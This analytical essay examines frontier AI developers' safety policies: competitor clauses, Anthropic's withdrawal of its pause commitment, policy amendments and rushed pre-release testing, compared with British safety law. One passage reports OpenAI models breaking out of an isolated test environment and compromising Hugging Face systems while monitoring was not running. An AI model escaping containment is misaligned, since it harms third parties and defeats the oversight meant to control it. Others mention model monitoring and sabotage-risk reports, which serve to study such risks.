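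Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not commit to rigorously confirming that a rival has been careless, announcing that it has relied on that carelessness, or staying more protective than the rival. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, considers the revision an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This reliance matters more when the company compares itself with competitors than when it answers most technical questions, because it has a commercial interest in the result of the comparison.

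Meta used to build a comparison with competitors into its threshold. Under version 1.1 of its policy, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, if a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's model would not do so uniquely and might never reach the threshold. Meta would then not have needed separate permission to relax its safeguards.

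In April 2026 Meta replaced that policy with one it called "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The description is fair on this point, because under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* a model reaches the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if a competitor's model would too. Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', and uses their evaluations and reported incidents when it assesses the remaining risk. This comparison can make a developer less cautious, but it can also make it more cautious, for example if criminals have already misused a similar model.

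### Anthropic's conditional duties

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will not commit to following the more demanding industry-wide recommendations on its own. It introduced this split in February 2026, when it withdrew its pause commitment.

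Appendix A of the policy says when Anthropic will hold itself to something close to the industry-wide standard anyway. The two duties that can require delay apply only to "highly capable" models. The table shows how they work:

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
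| Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A close competitor has weaker safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No duty to delay under the appendix |

Under another duty, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", competitors' safeguards can only raise Anthropic's standards. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay a model to do so.

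The last row of the table shows the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on a developer, and one careless company is enough to create it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, among them xAI, Amazon and NVIDIA. Perhaps few of them will ever build a highly capable model, but Anthropic would need strong evidence about every one that did.

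The bar for "highly capable" is also high. Anthropic must conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the automation of AI research has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress in AI. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for several months because of their skill at hacking, but that skill does not count towards the bar, so releasing them sooner would not have breached Appendix A.

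If Anthropic did have a clear lead, delaying would shrink that lead and so tend to end the duty to delay. Suppose the company is eight months ahead and considers a three-month lead no longer significant. If its rivals keep up their pace, it must spend up to five months making its model safe, after which the duty lapses even if the work is unfinished. Five months could be valuable, but the limit depends on how fast the rivals are moving, not on how long the safety work takes.

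Much of the wording leaves Anthropic to decide whether evidence is "clear" or "strong", whether a rival will have a model "soon" and whether its own lead is "significant". The company will match its rivals' precautions "as far as we can tell based on our best efforts". It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which states an intention but creates no duty.

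Anthropic's policy also allows the company to go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", even when it considers the risk from the industry as a whole to be high. It must then explain publicly how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide on other risk reports.

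These requirements make the argument harder to use unnoticed. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. But a published reason can be a bad one, and the people who approve it are still part of the company's own governance.

### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) explains, in a guide to writing a policy that satisfies the code, that companies that sign it commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. This standard also depends on what other companies do, but it is set by the best developers, so a careless competitor does not lower it.

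OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal-compliance document, differs from section 4.3. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. Its description of how OpenAI accepts risk and chooses safeguards makes no exception for cases where a rival has weaker safeguards. The document also covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or injuries.

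If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under section 4.3, it would therefore still have to meet the law's requirements as OpenAI itself describes them. It is uncertain how much protection this gives, because OpenAI also has considerable freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable. It could in principle treat a model as acceptable partly because other models are worse, though it would have to document a justification that the authorities could question.

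### Whether anyone has used the clauses

OpenAI does not appear to have used section 4.3. It had an obvious opportunity in 2026, when its Astra model became the first it classed as having Critical cyber capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI did not mention its rivals in connection with these measures, though it could have cited them as a reason to do less.

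OpenAI also justified Astra's release by pointing to its own safeguards, whether or not they were sufficient, and did not argue that other companies' models were just as dangerous. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model's new classification required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) cited the safeguards it had added, including stricter isolation during development and monitoring of customers' use of the model with tools.

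Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it most feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind may treat a rival's weak safeguards as one consideration among several without announcing it, so outsiders have little way to tell whether this has changed a decision.

The record so far is encouraging but short. OpenAI's clause was less than eighteen months old when the company released Astra, and Astra was near the front of the field. A developer that had fallen behind and faced months of further delay would be more tempted to use such a clause.

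### When restraint protects nobody

The best argument for these clauses is that a precaution can put one developer at a disadvantage without benefiting anyone else. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research or influence the others. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its own measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

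Once a rival has released a model without safeguards, a developer that removes its own adds no marginal risk only if everyone it was blocking switches to the rival's model. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a developer's model to build a weapon, and its safeguards block 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 90 switch to it, the developer's safeguards prevent nothing. If only 60 switch and the other 30 give up, because they do not know about the rival's model or find it harder to use, removing the safeguards would let 30 more attempts go ahead.

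The argument is much weaker for accidents that a developer's own model might cause. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A competitor's poor monitoring would not have made this breach any less harmful.

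Suppose a careless rival has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a developer independently has a 5% chance. The probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. If the developer drops some precautions and its own chance rises to 10%, that probability rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Dropping the precautions adds 4.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5 points it would add if the rival did not exist.

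Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this difference. It lists other companies' models as a consideration in deciding whether to release a model that people might misuse, but not in the corresponding test for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's section 4.3 covers all the capabilities the company tracks, including AI self-improvement. Its condition about overall risk should block most attempts to use the clause to weaken safeguards against accidents, provided OpenAI assesses that risk honestly.

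Conditional duties may also change what rivals do. If a developer promises to be careful whenever its rivals are, they have more reason to be careful themselves. With the invented payoffs used earlier to illustrate a race, a rival that expected to be copied would get 47.5 from full testing and 40 from cutting it, so it would test fully. Anthropic hopes for a similar effect, writing that its commitments "may help avoid an inadvertent 'race to the bottom'". But the rival has to be able to see what Anthropic is doing and believe that Anthropic would respond to a change, and vaguer wording makes that harder to believe.

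### The objections

When OpenAI published its clause, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Fortune that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI uses the same phrase, but presents the requirement to stay more protective than the rival as a way to avoid such a race.

The text partly supports each side. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in a capability area stronger than those of the most careless developer. But it could lower them to just above that developer's level, and lower them again if a still more careless company appeared. Preventing this depends on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI applies itself.

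This is close to the British critics' objection to leaving safety decisions with the firm that pays for precautions. A developer under pressure to release a model gains from concluding that a rival is careless and that changing its own safeguards would make little difference. Even an honest developer may reach these conclusions too readily. Its staff know their own safeguards in detail but may know the rival's only from rumour or a brief public document, so the rival's can easily look worse than they are.

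Still, a policy with no competitor clause would not necessarily be stricter in practice, because a developer that finds its promises too burdensome can rewrite the whole policy. A clause that sets out conditions in advance gives employees and outsiders something to hold the company to, and it may allow a limited change where the alternative is to abandon a safeguard. This defence is stronger for OpenAI's clause than for Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's provides for public acknowledgement.

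### Rivals whose safeguards nobody can see

Companies often cannot see a competitor's most important precautions. Outsiders can test whether a public model refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot easily test how its developer monitors users, protects the weights or controls the model internally. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI's published principles make it impossible to evaluate the company's security level. If careful readers cannot judge OpenAI's security from its own policy, OpenAI will often be unable to judge a rival's security.

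Read strictly, section 4.3 handles this well, because OpenAI must keep its own safeguards unless it can rigorously confirm that a rival lacks comparable ones. This would be easiest to confirm for a dangerous model that anyone can download, since users can run it without the developer's monitoring and may be able to train away its refusals. If the rival keeps the model on its own computers, rigorous confirmation might require the rival's cooperation, which a careless company has no reason to offer.

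If Anthropic cannot tell whether every close competitor has strong safeguards, its conditional duties to match them or to delay do not apply. A rival that keeps its safeguards secret therefore releases Anthropic from these duties, just as a careless one would. Anthropic could reverse this by presuming that its rivals are careful until it has strong evidence that they are not, but it would then risk holding back while careless rivals went ahead.

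Even with full information, it might not be clear which of two developers has the stronger safeguards. One may protect better against theft while the other is better at detecting misuse. OpenAI promises to remain "more protective" than its rival but does not explain how it would weigh one safeguard against another, so it could choose the comparison in which it does best.

### Two developers that cite each other

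Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models ready, and each has weak safeguards. Either model would give attackers all the help they need. If the first developer releases its model, the second can say truthfully that releasing its own adds almost nothing to the risk. Once the second model is out, the first developer can say the same about keeping its own on the market. Each developer's marginal risk is close to zero, but together they are responsible for the whole risk, which would not exist if both had held back.

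The reasoning fails because each developer treats the other's conduct as fixed. Anthropic's word "unavoidably" partly addresses this. A risk is avoidable if the other developer would withdraw or strengthen its model in exchange for Anthropic doing the same, so Anthropic should not count that risk in its own favour until it has tried to reach such an arrangement. Its policy requires an account of its engagement with other developers, but does not require it to seek an arrangement before counting the risk.

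If two developers had both adopted section 4.3, OpenAI's requirement to be more protective would stop them from using each other as an excuse at the same time, because they cannot each be more protective than the other. Both could still cite a third company with weaker safeguards than either. Google DeepMind's security rule lacks this limit, because two developers can match each other at any level, including a low one.

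### Small increases that add up

OpenAI requires that a change not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, but how much this limits risk depends on what the company compares the change with. Suppose it regards a 4% increase as not meaningful and compares the risk after each change with the risk just before it. Five 4% increases would each meet the condition, but together they would raise total risk by about 22%, and eighteen would double it.

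The same result would follow if five different developers each made one change of this size, and each could say that its own contribution was small. If the permitted increase is judged as a percentage of total risk, a careless rival also makes it larger. When the rival raises the total from 100 to 150, a 4% increase adds 6 instead of 4.

A fixed starting point would solve the problem for a single company. If OpenAI measured every change against the level of risk before it first used the clause, and kept the limit at 4%, the second change would exceed that limit. OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its biological threshold. Section 4.3 has no starting date and no limit on repeated changes. Increases spread over several companies would be harder to control, because somebody would have to add them up and decide how much of the total each company may cause.

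### The comparison with "reasonably practicable"

Under British safety law, a competitor's negligence doesn't excuse an employer's own. If the chemical plant in HSE's example needs a £50,000 safety valve, it needs one even if a rival runs a similar plant without it. Telling an inspector that the plant is still safer than the rival's would not settle whether it needs the valve.

In the British calculation, a firm can count business it would lose to competitors, but it has to put a value on that loss and show that it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. OpenAI's clause lets the company change a safeguard solely because a rival is careless, without showing that keeping the safeguard would cost it anything.

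A rule modelled on the British one would still have to make some allowance for marginal risk when the danger is misuse. In the example of the 90 blocked attackers, the safeguards prevented only a third as much harm once attackers could turn to the careless rival. But with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would still have to keep the safeguards unless they cost more than about three times their original benefit. The developer, not the regulator, would also have to prove that the attackers would go elsewhere.

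A British employer that relaxes its measures to the level of good practice still meets a standard that HSE recognises. In section 4.3, the reference point is instead whichever developer is careless enough to trigger the clause. A British employer worried about a dangerous competitor can also ask the inspectors to deal with it.

No inspectorate has authority over all frontier developers, and the companies recognise this gap. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments were adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and for government measures to change their incentives and monitor them. Under either proposal, a developer that found a rival careless could report that rival instead of lowering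 its own safeguards.

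## Developers rewriting their own safety policies

With a competitor clause, outsiders at least know in advance when a developer may do less. The power to amend a policy usually has no such conditions. A developer can follow its safety policy exactly and still yield to pressure, because it can change the policy before a promise becomes hard to keep. A monopolist that wrote its own rules could also rewrite them, so this weakness does not depend on competition.

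Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023 and had amended it eight times by July 2026. The most important amendment, in February 2026, withdrew Anthropic's promise to pause the training or release of models if its safeguards were not ready.

### Breach, amendment and reinterpretation

A developer breaches its safety policy when it fails to do what the text requires, and amends the policy when it changes the text. It reinterprets the policy when it keeps the text but applies it differently, for example by deciding that a borderline test result no longer counts as crossing a threshold. Outsiders can see an amendment if the developer publishes both versions, but they may never learn of a breach or reinterpretation unless the developer or an employee reveals it.

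Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026), and an entry from October 2024 lists four ways the company fell short of the first version. That version required tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous level. The shortfalls included not designing the tests in one area to establish this safety margin, replacing some test tasks named in the policy with others the company considered better without first amending the policy, and finishing one round of tests three days late.

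Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous, and it deserves credit for reporting lapses that outsiders would probably not have found. In three of the four cases, though, it responded partly by changing the rule. The new version dropped the sixfold figure, cleared up the ambiguity about test tasks and allowed more time between tests. These changes may all have been sensible, but a British factory owner who missed a legal deadline for an inspection could not have responded by extending it.

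### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Under the policy, the company would pause if a model was about to reach a capability level whose safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

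The commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. This much broader exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have kept believing that the promise was unconditional.

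Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, without the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those at ASL-3, but changed the starting point for future ones. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors were careless. It now promises weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic had committed to security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, but now lists this as a recommendation for the whole industry.

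### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for version 3.0. The first was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported to settle the question also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

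Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

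The difficulty of building safeguards is a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for when safeguards are not ready. Ambiguous tests are not a strong reason either, since Anthropic faced the same ambiguity in May 2025 and introduced its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends mainly on the claim that a pause by one company would do no good because competitors would carry on.

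Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the earlier policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause, possibly for years. This could have given everyone a misleading picture of the risk. The British critics made a similar point about managers who judged safety while being responsible for output, but Karnofsky made it from inside the company. Anthropic removed the incentive by dropping the requirement to adopt the safeguards or pause. It could instead have kept the requirement and let an outside body decide when a model had reached a threshold, which would have made the requirement harder for the company to avoid.

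### What replaced the commitment

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic reports its progress. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower one simply because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, neither very demanding, by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A more substantial goal was to build an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons that would match or outdo everyone taking part in its public reward programme for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished the system in October, almost three months early.

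Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund consider this a real gain, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions in such a structured way. But they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the public reaction that breaking a promise to pause would have.

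Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside review of these reports only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company's chief executive, its board, the official responsible for the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report omits this much. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish their disagreements. An amendment in April 2026 strengthened this arrangement by letting the Trust ask for a review at any time and approve the choice of reviewers.

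Another change, by contrast, loosened Anthropic's duty to share the complete reports with its staff. It was originally supposed to give them to everyone with ordinary security clearance. Since July 2026 it has had to give them to only 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly edited version. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which are reasonable concerns. But it had also counted on employees who saw the full report to object if the public version hid too much, and fewer employees are now able to do so.

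Anthropic can amend the policy with few outside checks. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It does not have to give advance notice, invite comments or get anyone else's consent.

### Whether Anthropic had bound itself

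In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had allowed for dropping key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

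Some critics thought this understated what the company had told people. One wrote in reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that people should hold it to that. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky accepted that such complaints were probably partly true, but was surprised at how few gave details of who had promised what.

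These are recollections of private conversations, so outsiders cannot check them. But Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment, which makes the recollections believable, and Williams and Freund conclude that the company did not correct a false impression. Karnofsky's memory of his own hopes is also limited evidence of what others at Anthropic said, because he did not work there when the company made the commitments, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

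Karnofsky is right about the text, but he concedes much of the general case against companies setting their own rules. As one of his critics argued, a company has not committed itself to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's post then asked, fairly, where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

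Others thought withdrawing the commitment was the best available choice. Williams and Freund were unhappy about it at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which they think was unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to play down the risk its models added. Or it could withdraw the commitment openly and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

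Withdrawing a rule openly is better than breaking it secretly, but Anthropic could have kept the rule and published a waiver, with reasons, each time it wanted to release a model without the required safeguards. This would have been usefully awkward, because the company would have had to defend each decision in light of the specific danger, instead of exempting all future releases at once.

### How to tell learning from giving way

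Developers need some power to amend their policies. The Robens committee complained that factory regulations were slow to change, and a safety policy that still relied on the tests of 2023 would be of little use in 2026. So an amendment is not in itself evidence of bad faith. Three kinds of evidence can help to show whether a developer has learned something or given way to pressure:

- **Timing:** whether the change came just before a model would have triggered the old rule.
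- **Direction:** whether the developer's changes always reduce what it has to do. Someone who is learning should sometimes discover that a rule was too weak.
- **Earlier reasons:** whether the developer had published the argument for the change before it needed the change.

An amendment shortly before a launch is, by itself, weak evidence that a developer changed its policy to suit the launch. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days and makes eight amendments at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the eight days before a launch is 1 − (52/60)⁸, or about 68%. The timing is stronger evidence if the amendment comes just before the first launch to which the amended rule would apply, since there is only one such launch. Even then, an honest developer may notice a fault in a rule only when it is about to apply it.

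The table applies these tests to four changes:

| Change | Timing | Direction | Earlier reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | Day before a major release | Weaker | Little sign of any |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard first applied | Weaker | Little sign of any |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Two weeks after it reported difficulty ruling out a threshold | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting | Some |
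| Anthropic revises its AI research threshold, July 2026 | Four months before it declared the threshold met | Weaker | Some |

### Persuasion and insiders

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, out of concern that a model might change people's beliefs on a large scale, for example in an election. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. The company had rated several earlier models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating at which the 2023 framework prohibited release.

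OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This is reasonable, because propaganda does its harm gradually and may never cause the sudden mass casualties that are the framework's main concern. But OpenAI introduced its new criteria for choosing which risks to track in the same document that dropped persuasion, so outsiders could not examine the criteria before the company relied on them. There is no public evidence that o3 would have scored "high", which makes it less likely that OpenAI made the change to escape the old rule.

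The timing of Anthropic's change looks worse, because it came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard was supposed to protect models from theft. The threats it excluded had previously been only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign state. The amendment excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or under a state's control. In its log, Anthropic calls the amendment "a minor revision" to a footnote.

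Anthropic's explanation was that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen if someone finds a general way around the safeguards than if an employee steals the model. It added that few employees would be capable of such a theft. This is plausible, but a single thief could put the stolen model online for everyone. Outsiders cannot readily tell whether Anthropic's security met the old standard on the day of the launch, which would be the most useful evidence. The amendment gave the company little if the standard was already met, but otherwise Anthropic would have been in breach of its own policy without it.

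### The pause commitment and the research threshold

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment when it was close to a threshold. On 10 February 2026 the company said that its latest model had not reached AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". A model at that level would have obliged Anthropic to publish a full argument that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

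This does not show that Anthropic was trying to escape the work. On the same day in February, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its operations, which covered much of the same material. It had also disclosed its difficulty with thresholds before it changed the policy, and the exception for careless competitors dated from October 2024. But it announced the withdrawal only on the day it took effect.

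Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points to another kind of pressure. In the same week, news broke that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic until Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of its model or face penalties. The ultimatum probably did not cause the rewrite. At least one goal in the new Roadmap is dated 19 February, five days before the release, and a rewrite on this scale must have taken much longer than five days.

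It is hard to tell whether Anthropic was learning or giving in to pressure, because the main reason it gave for the change was competitive pressure. The company learned that governments would not make its competitors stop, and concluded that it should not promise to stop alone. One can accept that it was sincere and still regard the episode as support for the critics, who said that a firm's own rules would give way when safety conflicted with production.

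Anthropic can meet the remaining threshold, for "highly capable" models, if automated research doubles the overall rate of AI progress. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) over a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that speeding up research is not enough if the overall rate stays the same. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would still not consider the threshold met.

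The company made the change because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is weaker evidence of that. The change still made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic later declared that it had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did so on 10 November in a filing for its sale of shares, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain, so it could have waited longer if it had been determined to avoid the label.

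### Pausing without a promise

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company continued development, and Amodei called halting it "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the pause.

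Anthropic also adopted a waiting period "as an experiment". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

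The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic withdrew its promise because it had lost interest in restraint. But the pause is voluntary. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as its current policy, so it had not yet written either measure into the document. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, but until then Anthropic can abandon them without amending its policy.

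### Who could change a British code

The Robens committee preferred codes of practice to statutory regulations partly because codes were easier to keep up to date. Amodei made a similar argument in October 2026 when, according to Mowshowitz, he defended version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. But under section 16 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the Health and Safety Commission approved codes, after consultation and with a minister's consent, so a firm could not rewrite them for itself. Under section 1, new regulations and codes were meant to "maintain or improve" the standards they replaced.

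Approved codes also had legal force. Failing to follow one was not in itself an offence, but if a prosecutor proved the failure, section 17 required the firm to show that it had complied with the law another way. A firm could therefore use a better method than the code's, which gave it much of the flexibility that developers want, but it had to be ready to justify its choice in court.

Critics of British industrial self-regulation objected to how much influence industry had over safety rules. In the North Sea, for example, officials negotiated the rules with the oil companies. The companies that would pay for a precaution helped decide whether the rules required it, while the people exposed to the danger had little say. The objection applies more strongly to an AI developer's safety policy, because the developer does not have to negotiate with officials.

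California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can still change it without permission. If the change is material, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets such requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI describes this framework as weaker than the company's main policy, with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this framework, too, on grounds of flexibility.

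If Calvin is right, the legally enforceable document has weaker requirements than the other, which Anthropic can rewrite with its own board's approval. A British employer who wanted a weaker approved code had to persuade a commission on which trade unions were represented.

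## Release deadlines and shortened safety testing

A developer under pressure can spend less time on the tests its safety policy requires without changing the policy. Outsiders find this harder to notice than a policy change, because a published test score looks the same whether the testers had two months or four days.

The evaluation window is the time between when a model is ready to test and when its developer decides whether to release it. If the developer has fixed the launch date and training runs a week late, the window is a week shorter.

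### What has to fit into the evaluation window

Automated tests are the quickest part of safety testing. A computer gives the model thousands of questions or tasks and scores the answers. The scores will be too low if the testers set the model up badly, so they also have to draw out its full ability by giving it tools and better instructions or by fine-tuning it (training it further on relevant examples). Red-teamers, specialists who act as attackers, look for ways to make the model do harm. Trials with human participants, which might compare novices who have the model's help in a laboratory with novices who do not, can take months.

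Outside evaluators need time to learn how the model works and design their own tests. Whoever decides on the release then has to read the results, and engineers have to fix any faults and test the fixes.

Some of this work can overlap, and testers can begin on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of the model. But repairs come last, so a delay is most likely to reduce the time left for them. Suppose a developer allows ten working days for testing, two for reading the results and three for repairs. If training finishes five days late and the launch date stays the same, only ten days remain. Testing and reading the results take twelve, so the developer would run out of time even if the model passed every test and needed no repairs.

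A check just before release comes too late for some risks, because a developer's own staff use new models first. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an evaluation of the model's behaviour that could block internal use as well.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that safety staff had felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party, and the testers did the evaluations in one week.

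All three were anonymous, but a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed the central fact. This person said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

OpenAI had also prepared for the short window. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. This fallback made it easier to act on a bad result, because OpenAI could still have kept its launch date. But it would have worked only if someone recognised the bad result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little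 time to analyse the scores.

The single week covered only the tests under the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers had tested successive versions since early March. Staff expected the model to pass, and nobody has shown that the tests missed a dangerous ability. The episode is good evidence that the launch date determined how long the tests lasted, but it does not show that the public was harmed.

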